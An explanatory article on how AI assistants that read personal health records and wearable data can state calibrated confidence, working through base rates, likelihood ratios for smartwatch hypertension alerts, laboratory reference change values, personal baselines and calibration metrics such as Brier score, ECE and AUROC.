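# Calibrated uncertainty when an AI assistant interprets a person's own health data over time

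## Personal health records, the assistants that read them, and what calibrated confidence means

AI assistants that interpret personal health data are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that read a person's medical records, blood tests and watch readings and explain them. Several large technology companies released one to the public in 2026. A user might connect five years of blood tests and watch data, then ask whether anything is wrong. Any useful answer makes claims (the cholesterol has risen, the heart rate is normal for someone of that age), and each claim conveys some degree of certainty, even without a number. An assistant is well calibrated if its claims prove true about as often as its stated confidence implies. Overconfident warnings can send healthy people for tests they don't need, and overconfident reassurance can keep ill people from seeking care.

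More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Watches and rings add to the demand because they produce data faster than their owners can make sense of it. In a poll of 2,000 UK adults, 60% had at some point looked at such data and not understood it, according to Boxall's *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them* (2026). David Shaywitz, in the Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026), describes a runner whose tracker used to report a heart rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies) of 60, which gave him "more stress than clarity". The runner now gives his data to Claude, which explains it instead of giving him a score.

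Many of the questions people ask are about change. When Anthropic, the company behind Claude, launched its health features, its product lead Amol Avasare gave Fortune (2026) the example "How has this number changed over time?" OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) includes "How's my cholesterol trending?" Answering such questions well requires knowing where every data point came from, as well as reading the values.

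### What the assistant receives

The blood tests in a five-year record are sparse. Someone who has an annual check-up has five cholesterol results, perhaps from more than one laboratory. The watch data are dense and usually reach the assistant as summaries. Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* lists steps, resting heart rate, heart rate variability, blood oxygen, weight and sleep stages among the Apple Health data that Claude can read. A scale measures weight directly, but sleep stages are derived measurements, which software estimates from movement and pulse. Google has taken this kind of estimation further. *Track subtle changes in your body with Health Guardian features* (Thng, 2026) describes one new feature that estimates monthly blood pressure trends from pulse and motion at the wrist, without a cuff or calibration, and another that estimates trends in insulin resistance (how poorly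 the body responds to the hormone that controls blood sugar) without a blood sample.

Health records can also be incomplete or out of date. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after the user has stopped taking it. Its help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, adds that other apps may withhold some of their own metrics, such as a sleep score, or calculate them differently. Anthropic notes that a user who has only just begun to track something may have too little history for a trend. Some gaps may also be hidden. Thng writes that Google's sensor model can "fill in the blanks" when a device captures incomplete data. This is reasonable, but an assistant that later uses the data needs a way to distinguish the values a sensor recorded from those software supplied.

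A change of device can also affect the readings. In September, Apple (2026) announced watches that measure heart rate variability as often as every five minutes, 24 times more often than before, and report two variants of it for different purposes. A user who upgraded that month has years of sparse readings followed by a few weeks of dense ones. A jump in the average after the upgrade may come from the new watch rather than from a change in the user's heart.

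When a doctor orders a test for a symptom, the symptom has already made some conditions more likely than they are in the general population. The result answers a specific question, and the person who reads it has usually examined the patient. A user with five years of data has no symptom and no particular question, and something unusual in any of dozens of series might be taken for a finding. More data is easy to buy, and Apple plans to sell a panel of over 50 laboratory markers through its Health app for $119. *Large language models in medical time series analysis* (Han, Beyan and colleagues, 2026) adds that continuous signals are hard to interpret because their meaning depends on the order of events, on how several signals move together and on how the particular patient differs from others.

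### What the companies offer

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group in January 2026 and to US adults generally in July. Users can connect Apple Health, Health Connect on Android, and records from supported US hospital systems. OpenAI offers to compare a new result with earlier ones, summarise what has changed since the last appointment, and explore how sleep and exercise relate to a person's routine.

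Anthropic introduced similar connections in January for paying US subscribers. It says Claude can summarise a medical history, explain test results in plain language and "detect patterns across fitness and health metrics". It also says it designed Claude to acknowledge its uncertainty, which is the closest any of the companies comes to promising calibration.

Google turned its Fitbit app into Google Health in May. *A new era for your health and wellness* (Google, 2026) presents the app as a single place for wearable data, Apple Health, Health Connect and medical records. The app's assistant, Google Health Coach, costs $9.99 a month. Google (2026) describes it as a fitness trainer, sleep expert and wellness adviser that will also summarise medical records for users in the United States.

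Apple's redesigned Health app, which the company promised for later in 2026, is less conversational. It summarizes recent data, updating the summaries through the day, and calculates a "Health Age" that compares a user's measurements with their actual age. The Health Age can also include laboratory results.

None of the four companies claims that its product diagnoses anything. OpenAI says its product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", and Anthropic tells users that its product is "not a medical device". Google describes its blood pressure trends as "not a prescreener for hypertension", and Apple says its Vitals app is for wellness purposes only. But some of these products now notify users without being asked. OpenAI lets ChatGPT send "proactive updates", for example when it detects a new trend in a user's Apple Health data, and Google's new features can notify a user that something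 needs attention. These messages are alerts, which have their own regulatory history.

### Alerts, assistants and the US rules

Some watch features that check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, are medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed before they went on sale. Because such a feature checks for one condition and gives one kind of output, a company can test it on people whose heart rhythm is known from a medical-grade recording and count the mistakes. The federal regulation on over-the-counter electrocardiogram software requires makers to do this and to report how many true cases the algorithm catches, along with a measure of its false alarms. For software that checks a watch's optical signal for an irregular pulse, the label must include a summary of the clinical testing.

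Nobody can produce one such figure for an assistant that answers any question about any record. Han and colleagues draw the same contrast in engineering terms. Older models of physiological signals output a fixed label or a risk score. People now attach language models to them because a label isn't enough for someone who wants an explanation, but an explanation is much harder to mark right or wrong.

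An assistant's legal status depends partly on whom it advises and what kind of data it analyses. Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with medical decisions, from the definition of a medical device, but only when it advises health professionals, who can check the reasoning for themselves. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives such support to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Exempt software may analyse a single blood glucose result, which FDA treats as medical information, but not the stream from a continuous glucose monitor, which FDA treats as a "pattern". Five annual cholesterol results look like medical information, and a year of readings from a medical sensor looks like a pattern, though FDA acknowledges that there is a continuum between the two.

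The other way to avoid FDA's device requirements is its wellness policy. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, replaced a 2019 version, though Henry Roberts of the FDA told manufacturers that its basic tenets had not changed. The law already excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. For low-risk wellness products that do count as devices, the agency does not intend to enforce requirements such as notifying it before sale, according to the Digital Medicine Society's summary. The new version adds conditions for wearables that estimate things like blood pressure without breaking the skin, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026). The maker must not intend the product to diagnose, prevent or treat a disease, or to replace a device that FDA has authorised.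 The output must not prompt specific clinical action, and it must not include values that mimic clinical ones unless the maker has validated them.

The companies' disclaimers fit these conditions closely, but it is less clear whether the products do, because the Congressional Research Service also points out that the guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products. A high A1c result (a measure of average blood sugar over some months) seems hard to explain without mentioning diabetes.

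A wellness product may suggest that its user see a professional, but Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, reads the guidance as allowing this only if the notification mentions no specific disease and no diagnostic threshold. On that reading, the notification cannot tell the user how probable a particular disease is. Users of a cleared alert can at least look up how often it errs. Thng's announcement of the Google features refers to clinical validation and to an article in *Nature* on the accuracy of the insulin resistance feature, but it contains no error rates. Boxall, who has worn several of these devices for months, similarly complains that the features come with too little explanation for a user to interpret them.

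### Measures of error and of confidence

Suppose 20 of 1,000 watch owners have atrial fibrillation. The base rate is the share of people who have the condition, before considering any new result, which here is 2%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the watch flags. If it flags 18 of the 20, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. If it does not flag 931 of the other 980, its specificity is 95%.

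The watch has flagged 67 people, of whom 18 have atrial fibrillation and 49 do not. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%. Someone who has just received an alert would want this figure, which is far below both the 90% and the 95%.

Calibration and discrimination describe the confidence of whoever interprets the alert. Suppose an assistant tells each of the 67 people that they have a 27% chance of atrial fibrillation. It is perfectly calibrated, because 27% of them have it. But it has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to true statements than to false ones, because it gives everyone the same probability.

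Suppose a second assistant looks at the rest of each person's record and says 90% to all 18 who have the condition and 80% to all 49 who do not. Its discrimination is perfect, since every ill person gets a higher number than every healthy one. Its calibration is very poor, because it told 49 people without the condition that they very probably have it. An assistant needs both properties, and doing well on one is not evidence of doing well on the other. Researchers have formulas for scoring both, but these need many answers with known outcomes, while the user has one answer and may wait years for the outcome.

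### Three separate uncertainties

"How sure are you?" is several questions in one when it concerns a trend in someone's own data. Suppose a user's resting heart rate has gone from 58 to 64 beats a minute over a year, and the user bought a new watch partway through.

The measurement itself may be wrong. Perhaps the new watch reads higher than the old one, or the summary covers different hours of the night. Clinicians often stop here. Over a month of appointments Boxall showed his wearable data to doctors, nurses and paramedics, and all of them told him that such devices were not very reliable. (They ran their own tests, which found nothing wrong. He says himself that this is an anecdote.)

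Even if the measurement is right, the change may be noise. Everybody's heart rate drifts with sleep, heat, alcohol and minor infections, and a change of six beats may be within this person's ordinary range. To judge that, an assistant needs the person's baseline, which is their own usual level and spread. A population average is not enough, because a six-beat change that is ordinary for one person could be large for someone whose readings hardly vary.

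If the change is real, it may or may not matter for health. The user may have stopped running, started a new medicine or developed an overactive thyroid. The watch data alone can hardly distinguish these causes, so telling them apart depends mostly on base rates, symptoms and further tests.

Uncertainty compounds with each step of an interpretation. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that the readings are right, 70% sure that the rise is more than noise if they are, and thinks that a real rise of this kind reflects illness one time in five. The chance that the rise reflects illness is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 13%. Each step sounds fairly ordinary, but nobody should state with confidence that the rise reflects illness.

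The largest source of doubt also depends on the type of data. With a cholesterol result from a good laboratory, there is little doubt about the measurement and more about whether a small rise since last year is real. With a blood pressure trend estimated at the wrist, the doubt about the measurement itself may be the largest. A single verdict, such as the failing heart-health grade one journalist got after sharing his watch data, hides the source of the doubt. Advice to consult a professional also hides it if it appears under every answer, and it doesn't distinguish nearly certain claims from near guesses. The user also can't tell from it whether to check a doubtful reading with a proper instrument, collect a few more weeks of data on a doubtful trend, or ask a doctor what a result means.

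## Calculations from base rates: why healthy people's data often look abnormal

In the atrial fibrillation example above, the watch flagged 67 people and only 18 of them had the condition. Counting people gives that answer, and so does Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability when a new result arrives. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then:

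odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a result multiplies the odds that a condition is present. For an alert, it equals the sensitivity divided by the share of people without the condition who get an alert. In the example, this is 90% / 5%, or 18. The base rate of 2% is equivalent to odds of about 0.0204, which the alert raises to 0.0204 × 18, or 0.367. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability after an alert is 0.367 / 1.367, or about 27%, as before.

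Although eighteen is a large factor, atrial fibrillation is still unlikely after the alert because so few of these people had it to begin with. Similarly, in *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, physicians confirmed it in only 220 of the 1,700 people who got a "possible AF" notice from a home monitor.

### The same alert at two ages

The Apple Watch's alert for hypertension (high blood pressure) is a useful example because Apple published the counts. Roughly every two hours, the watch records a minute of the optical pulse signal, and software scores each recording for signs of hypertension. The watch does not measure blood pressure. If the average waking score over 30 days passes a threshold, the wearer gets an alert. The FDA cleared the feature in September 2025 (FDA, 2025).

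Apple (2025) tested its watch's hypertension alert on people with no diagnosis of hypertension, who wore the watch and measured their blood pressure with an arm cuff twice a day for 30 days. Of 2,229 people who enrolled, 1,863 produced usable data. Of these, 585 had hypertension, defined as an average cuff reading of at least 130 for the upper number or 80 for the lower one. The watch alerted 241 of them, a sensitivity of 41.2%. It did not alert 1,179 of the 1,278 people without hypertension, a specificity of 92.3%. The likelihood ratio of an alert is therefore 0.412 / 0.077, or 5.35.

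The absence of an alert also has a likelihood ratio. It is the share of people with hypertension who get no alert divided by the share of people without hypertension who get none, which is 0.588 / 0.923, or 0.64. A ratio of 1 would carry no information, and 0.64 is not very far from 1. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* describes an alert as moderate evidence for hypertension and the absence of one as weak evidence against it.

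Jordana Cohen and colleagues (2026), in a research letter in *JAMA*, worked out what this means for different wearers. They took base rates from a national health survey, using 3,983 participants who represented the 127 million US adults eligible to use the feature, according to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*. Among those under 30, 14% had hypertension without knowing it. An alert raises the odds from 0.163 to 0.87, which is a probability of 47%. Among those aged 60 or over, the base rate was 45%, and the same alert raises the odds from 0.82 to 4.4, which is a probability of 81%.

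The table also includes the groups from *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* (University of Utah). The base rate for all eligible adults is calculated from the published predictive values.

| Group | Before 30 days of wear | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| All eligible adults | about 29% | 69% | 21% |
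| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

A 65-year-old whose watch has given no alert is still more than twice as likely to have hypertension as a 25-year-old who has never worn one. Cohen told MedTech Dive that no alert "provides limited reassurance", particularly in older and higher-risk adults. About 37 million of the 127 million eligible people have undiagnosed hypertension. If everyone eligible wore the watch, about 15 million of those 37 million would get an alert and 22 million would not, while another 7 million people without hypertension would get a false alert. The letter's warning is mostly about the people the watch misses. HealthDay's *Apple Watch may not identify all individuals with undiagnosed hypertension* (2026) quotes its statement that false reassurance "may discourage some individuals with undiagnosed hypertension" from getting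 proper screening.

The likelihood ratios 5.35 and 0.64 reproduce every row of the table to within rounding, so the calculation used the same accuracy for everyone and only the base rates differ. The table therefore can't show that the feature is more accurate in some groups than in others, although MedTech Dive read it that way. The watch's actual accuracy probably does vary with age. Apple found lower sensitivity and higher specificity in people under 60, so the true figure for a 25-year-old may not be 47% (the letter's margin of error is 39% to 56%). Apple found no clinically meaningful difference by race or skin tone after adjusting for age, weight and blood pressure.

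The watch gave false alerts to 99 people without hypertension, but 53 of them had elevated blood pressure, just below the cut-off. It flagged 17% of people in that range and under 5% of people with normal readings.

The positive predictive value depends on who wears the device, so estimates for similar devices can differ widely. In *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, Folmsbee assumed 10 million users and a 20% base rate of hypertension, and calculated 640,000 false alerts and a predictive value of 56%. Folmsbee, a primary care provider, thinks the exact accuracy hardly matters because clinics could not see everyone who gets an alert. Yesil (2026), in *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening*, gives a predictive value of 80.6% for the system that Google Research announced in November 2026 in *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors*.

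The watch's positive results were correct 80.6% of the time in a sample of 196 people, and the published percentages fit only if 76 of them had hypertension, a base rate of 39%. Among US adults under 30, where hypertension is less common, a positive result would be correct about 52% of the time. The watch found 50 of the 76 cases and a clinic cuff found 42, both with a specificity of 90%. The difference in cases found was not statistically significant, according to 赵熙熙 (2026) in *智能手表也能检测高血压了*, a Chinese news report on the study, so the result doesn't establish that the watch detects hypertension better than the cuff.

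Google's comparison also shows how much a follow-up reading changes the probability of hypertension. Measured against 24-hour monitoring, a high reading from the clinic cuff had a likelihood ratio of about 5.5 and a normal one about 0.5. For the 25-year-old whose probability is 47% after an Apple alert, a high clinic reading would raise it to about 83%, and a normal one would lower it only to about 30%, still twice the base rate. These figures are rough because they assume that the watch and the cuff make errors independently and that one study's ratios apply to another's definition of hypertension. But they support the advice of Adam Bress, the letter's senior author, that clinicians follow a good office measurement with one outside the office. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) reports that the alert itself encourages wearers to measure at home for seven days.

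### Many measurements of one healthy person

A reference interval holds the middle 95% of results from healthy people. One healthy result in 20 therefore falls outside it by design. If a healthy person has 20 tests and the results are independent of each other, the chance that all 20 fall inside is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%. The other 64% of healthy people have at least one abnormal result. With 50 tests, about the size of the panel that Apple plans to sell, the figure is 92%. (Some tests, cholesterol among them, have cut-offs that reflect risk of disease instead of the healthy 95%. For those, the share of healthy people outside can be much larger.)

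Results from one blood sample are not fully independent. For example, haemoglobin and haematocrit both reflect how many red cells are in the blood, so they tend to be low together. With 20 tests, this correlation leaves the average at one abnormal result per healthy person, but fewer people have any, and those who do tend to have several. In the extreme case, where all 20 tests measure the same thing, 5% of healthy people have 20 abnormal results and everyone else has none. An assistant that counts two low red-cell measures as separate signs of anaemia therefore overstates the evidence.

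Bayes' rule shows that a person with a single mild abnormality is still unlikely to have a rare disease. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a certain marker is out of range in 60% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. An out-of-range result then has a likelihood ratio of 60% / 5%, or 12, and raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to 1.2%. If the disease usually disturbs other markers on the panel and these are normal, the probability falls, and an explanation that discusses only the abnormal result omits that evidence.

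Suppose a watch measures heart rate variability every day, and its app flags any day more than one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) below the user's baseline. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), 15.9% of values lie that low, so the app flags about 58 days a year in a person whose health never changes. A threshold of two standard deviations flags only about eight, but it also misses more ill days. If an illness lowers the user's average by one standard deviation, the first threshold flags half of the ill days and the second flags only 16%.

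An app that tracks ten independent signals and flags any that fall more than one standard deviation below the user's average will flag at least one on 82% of days. A user who asks every morning whether anything looks off can therefore get a yes on most days.

These figures assume that the values follow a bell curve, that the app knows the baseline exactly and that the body isn't drifting with the seasons or with age. The expected 58 days a year holds even if the days aren't independent, but the flags then bunch together. If each day's value has a correlation of 0.5 with the day before, a low day is followed by another about 39% of the time, compared with 16% for independent days. Most people see a trend in three bad days in a row, but when one short night or one cold affects several mornings, such runs are common and mean much less than they seem to.

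Apple's alert is a real example of correlation between repeated tests. The software makes a new assessment every 30 days, or about 24 in two years. If each had an independent 7.7% chance of a false alert, 85% of people without hypertension would get at least one. Innolitics, a consultancy for medical software makers, reports from the regulatory file that specificity in a two-year study was 86.4%, or 92.5% among people with normal blood pressure. If the 86.4% figure accounts for alerts at any time in the two years, as it appears to, only about 14% of people without hypertension had a false alert.

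So the watch mostly flags the same people repeatedly, presumably because something about their pulse resembles hypertension. This limits the number of false alarms, but it also makes a second alert add little to the first. An assistant that multiplied the odds by 5.35 again would raise the 25-year-old's estimated probability of hypertension from 47% to 82% on almost no new evidence.

### How large a change between two results has to be

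A user asks whether their cholesterol has gone up since last year. *Variation in Laboratory Reports* explains that everyone has a set point for each blood test, around which their results fluctuate. Part of the fluctuation is biological, and part comes from the imprecision of the laboratory's method. Laboratories express each part as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. CVi is the coefficient for biological variation within a person, and CVa is the coefficient for the laboratory's method.

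The two are independent, so their squares add, and a single result has a spread of √(CVi² + CVa²) around the set point. The difference between two results contains the random variation of both. Its variance is twice as large and its spread √2 times as large. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so if the set point has not moved, 95% of differences will be smaller than:

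reference change value = 1.96 × √2 × √(CVi² + CVa²)

The formula comes from Harris and Yasaka, and *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of Croatian national recommendations, advises using it for tests on which people differ a lot from each other. Published variation figures turn it into numbers. These are from *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*:

| Test | CVi | CVa | Reference change value (95%) |
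|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.6% | 1.05% | 3% |
| Potassium | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13% |
| Glucose | 5.6% | 2.23% | 17% |
| Cholesterol | 5.95% | 1.95% | 17% |
| Creatinine (kidney function) | 5.95% | 4.59% | 21% |
| ALT (a liver enzyme) | 19.4% | 5.59% | 56% |

For cholesterol, √(5.95² + 1.95²) is 6.26%, and multiplying by √2 and by 1.96 gives 17.4%. If last year's result was 200 mg/dL, this year's has to differ by about 35 before normal variation becomes an unlikely explanation. A rise to 225 is within normal variation, although a level of 225 may still matter. A 50% rise in ALT, from 30 to 45, is also within normal variation.

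The answer depends on the laboratory. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* used variation figures of 4.7% and 2.5% for creatinine, which give a reference change value of 15%, compared with 21% in the table. A rise of 18% exceeds the first value but not the second, and the user's record probably doesn't contain the figures that apply. If the two results come from different laboratories, any systematic difference between their methods also contributes to the change. The formula also assumes that within-person variation is the same for everyone, according to *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results*, but some people's results vary more than others'.

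The symmetrical formula doesn't make sense for tests that vary a lot. For example, direct bilirubin (a pigment that the liver clears) has a reference change value of 103%, but no result can fall by more than 100%. Specialists now recommend a method that uses logarithms and gives separate limits for rises and falls. For direct bilirubin, the limits are about +172% and −63%. For cholesterol, they are +19% and −16%, which are close enough to symmetrical that the simple formula introduces little error.

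*The Future of Tumor Markers* describes a difference below the reference change value as likely insignificant. That is reasonable when a real change was already unlikely, but this threshold misses many real changes. If a user's true cholesterol level rises by exactly the reference change value, the measured difference will be smaller than that value half the time. An assistant can say that a 12% rise is within normal variation, but it should not tell the user that nothing has changed.

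The multiple-testing problem also applies to comparisons over time. Someone who compares 20 independent results with last year's has a 64% chance of seeing at least one "significant" change even if their health hasn't changed. The laboratory in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* used a 99% limit instead, replacing 1.96 with 2.58 to keep false alarms at 1% per test. That would lower the chance of at least one false alarm from 64% to 18%, but it would raise the threshold for a significant change in cholesterol from 17% to 23%.

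### The highest and the lowest of many results

The reference change value applies to two results that someone chose before seeing them, such as last year's and this year's. Someone looking for a trend in five years of annual results is drawn to the highest and lowest instead. Five results make ten pairs, and the highest and lowest are the pair that differs most. In a person whose set point has not changed, those two differ by more than the reference change value about 29% of the time. With ten results, the figure is about 63%. A statement such as "your cholesterol has risen 20% from its low in 2023" can therefore be accurate even when the change is only noise.

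Picking out the highest and lowest of several results makes a comparison less reliable, but the assistant can correct for this by raising the threshold. With five results, the gap between the highest and lowest stays within 3.86 standard deviations for 95% of stable people, compared with 2.77 for two results, so for cholesterol the two have to differ by about 24% to suggest a real change. It is better to compare the newest result with the average of the earlier ones. An average of four results is steadier than any one of them, so the threshold for cholesterol falls from 17% to about 14% and the test can detect smaller changes.

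Extreme results also tend to look better at the next test, an effect called regression to the mean. A very high result is usually high partly because the person's set point is high and partly because random variation pushed it up that day. The set point stays the same at the next test, but the random variation is new and averages zero.

How much of the excess disappears depends on the individuality index, which is the spread of a person's own results over time divided by the spread between people. Shah, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers*, found values of roughly 0.7 to 1.2 for potassium, glucose, sodium and calcium, and roughly 0.2 to 0.6 for the size and number of red blood cells. The share of an excess that should remain at the next test is 1 / (1 + index²), which is half at an index of 1 and about 86% at 0.4.

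Suppose the average potassium level is 4.2 and a user's result is 5.2. With an index of 1, the best guess for the next test is 4.7, even without treatment. If the user gives up bananas in the meantime, a fall to 4.7 will make the diet seem to have worked. That fall of 0.5 is also only about 10%, which is within potassium's reference change value of 13%.

When the assistant has a good personal baseline and nothing has really changed, days more than one standard deviation below baseline average about 1.5 standard deviations below it. If days are independent, the days that follow them average exactly at baseline, so whatever the user tried that evening will appear to have helped. It is fairer to leave out the reading that raised the concern and compare the average of several later readings with the average from before it.

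### Population ranges and personal baselines

A person's result can change a lot and still stay within the population range. Creatinine rises as the kidneys filter less, and a typical range for men is about 0.7 to 1.3 mg/dL. A man who goes from 0.8 to 1.1 stays within that range, but his creatinine has risen by 38%, well beyond either reference change value for the test. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* likewise notes that a patient can get markedly worse on electrical tests of the eye without leaving the normal range. The problem is greatest for tests with a low individuality index. According to *Post-analytical laboratory work*, population ranges are less useful when the index is below 1.4, and especially below 0.6.

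The obvious remedy, building a range from the person's own past results, can produce many false alarms when there are few of them. Suppose a user whose health is stable has five annual results, and the assistant defines normal as their average plus or minus two standard deviations. If the assistant knew the person's true average and standard deviation, about 5% of new results would fall outside the range. Because it has to estimate both from five results, about 14% do. With ten results, the figure is about 9%.

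Shah and colleagues used nearly two billion blood test results from Israel, the United States and South Korea to compare three kinds of range: ordinary population ranges, personal ranges built from each patient's history, and ranges from their own model, NORMA. NORMA is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. It predicts a patient's next result from their age, sex, and earlier results with dates. To obtain a range, the researchers condition the prediction on the next result being normal by population standards, then take the middle 95% of the predicted values. The range therefore still reflects the population standard, however long the patient's history is.

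The outpatient part of the study is closest to an assistant user's situation. It covers 1.45 million Israeli adults with at least five earlier results on the same test. Population ranges flagged 29.6% of results, NORMA 39.1% and personal ranges 46.8%. The other two methods could not flag fewer results than population ranges, because the researchers counted anything outside the population range as abnormal under all three. It is more informative to compare the methods on results within the population range, of which personal ranges flagged 27% and NORMA 12%.

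After adjustment for age and sex, flags from the personal ranges carried almost no information about who would die. The personal baseline still has some value, because mortality was higher the further a result lay from the patient's own average. The problem seems to be the cut-off, which flags many small deviations along with the large ones when the history is short. NORMA's flags did better. Among patients whose results were normal by the population range, 30 of every 100 flagged by NORMA died and 46 developed chronic kidney disease during up to ten years of follow-up, compared with 24 and 39 of every 100 flagged by personal ranges.

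In the Israeli data, 49% of the tests NORMA flagged were followed by a result outside the population range, a median of 8.7 months later. This is weaker evidence of early detection than it sounds, because a result outside the range isn't itself a disease, and people who keep having tests will sometimes get one by chance, particularly if their earlier results were near the edge. Interpreting the 49% requires the corresponding share among similar patients whom NORMA did not flag. NORMA was also no better overall than the population range at ranking patients by their risk of death (0.752 against 0.758, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

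The range was also not fully personal in the outpatient data. One version of NORMA roughly doubles the width of its range when a patient's past results vary twice as much, but the version the researchers used on the Israeli patients barely changes the width. That version presumably adapted more to a person's usual level than to how much their results fluctuate. It also doesn't account for medicines or existing illnesses. All the outcomes come from old records, and Shah and colleagues say that only prospective trials can show whether such ranges speed up diagnosis.

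A personal baseline is most useful when the test hardly varies within one person, the history includes perhaps ten or more results from the same laboratory, and the change from baseline is gradual. Creatinine can vary this little, and NORMA's creatinine flags were associated with about three times the mortality. One person's glucose or potassium results vary nearly as much as results differ between people, so a personal range adds much less for those tests. A personal range based on only three or four results of any test will mostly produce extra alerts.

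A personal baseline can also hide disease. If someone's fasting glucose has been 118 for six years, that is normal for them but above the usual limit for healthy people. For this reason, Shah and colleagues had to exclude patients whose own average lay outside the population range. An assistant that reports "no change from your baseline" would be correct about the trend but would miss six years of raised blood sugar.

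## How stated confidence is scored, and what the scores miss for one person

The calculations so far give the probability a well-informed assistant would state. A real assistant may state a different one, and researchers measure the difference by checking many of its claims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard measures need only two inputs per claim, the stated confidence and a judgement of whether the claim was correct. In the formulas below, p is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, y is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of claims.

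### The Brier score and calibration error

Suppose an assistant gives ten warnings, each at 90% confidence, and seven prove true. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Each true warning adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 2.5, and the score is 0.25. If the assistant had stated 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21. An assistant that says 50% to everything also scores 0.25.

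No constant confidence would have beaten 70%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the score for an assistant that states the same confidence q every time and is right in a share a of cases. It is a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q², which rearranges to:

Brier score = a(1 − a) + (q − a)²

The second term is the penalty for misstated confidence, and it is zero only when q equals a. In the example, the two terms are 0.21 and 0.04. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, because nobody can expect to improve it by stating a probability they don't believe. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score as its main measure for that reason.

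The signed calibration gap leaves out the square:

signed calibration gap = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)

Here the gap is 0.9 − 0.7, or +0.2, and the plus sign means overconfidence. But errors in opposite directions cancel. If an assistant states 90% confidence in ten claims and 50% in another ten, and seven in each group prove true, the gap is zero even though its confidence was off by 20 points in both groups.

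Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling by first sorting the claims into bins of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ over bins of (claims in bin / N) × |share true in bin − average confidence in bin|

For those 20 claims it is 0.2. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of claims that proved true on the vertical axis. A calibrated assistant's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident assistant's points fall below it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, prefer the plot to any single number because the same model can overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones.

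ECE also depends on where researchers draw the bins. Suppose an assistant states 62% confidence for ten claims, nine of which are true, and 68% for ten others, four of which are true. A single bin from 60% to 70% has an average confidence of 65% and 13 true claims out of 20, also 65%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 65% raises the ECE to 0.28 for the same answers.

Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). A perfectly calibrated assistant that says 70% ten times usually won't be right exactly seven times, and because ECE takes absolute values, these chance deviations don't cancel out. On average, its ECE is 0.11 with ten answers and about 0.04 with a hundred. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 answers and 15 bins each time, and the measured error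 was consistently well above zero. They found less bias when bins held equal numbers of answers than when they had equal widths. *V-ECE* (2026) uses a classification algorithm instead of bins to fit the relation between confidence and accuracy.

### Why calibration is not enough

An assistant can get an ECE of zero without reading anyone's data if it states the base rate to everyone, as the first assistant in the atrial fibrillation example did.

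The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of false alarms (one minus specificity) at every possible cut-off. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = probability that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as a bet. Someone draws one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bets that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets they win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

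The measures rate the two assistants in that example very differently:

| Measure | Says 27% to everyone | Says 90% to the ill and 80% to the healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Signed calibration gap | 0 | +0.56 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The first assistant scores better on three of the four measures but is useless to the people who ask it. The second is misleading but easy to repair. A developer who knows the outcomes can replace its 80% with something near zero and its 90% with something near 100%. Recalibration like this changes the numbers but keeps their order, so it can't improve discrimination and wouldn't help the first assistant.

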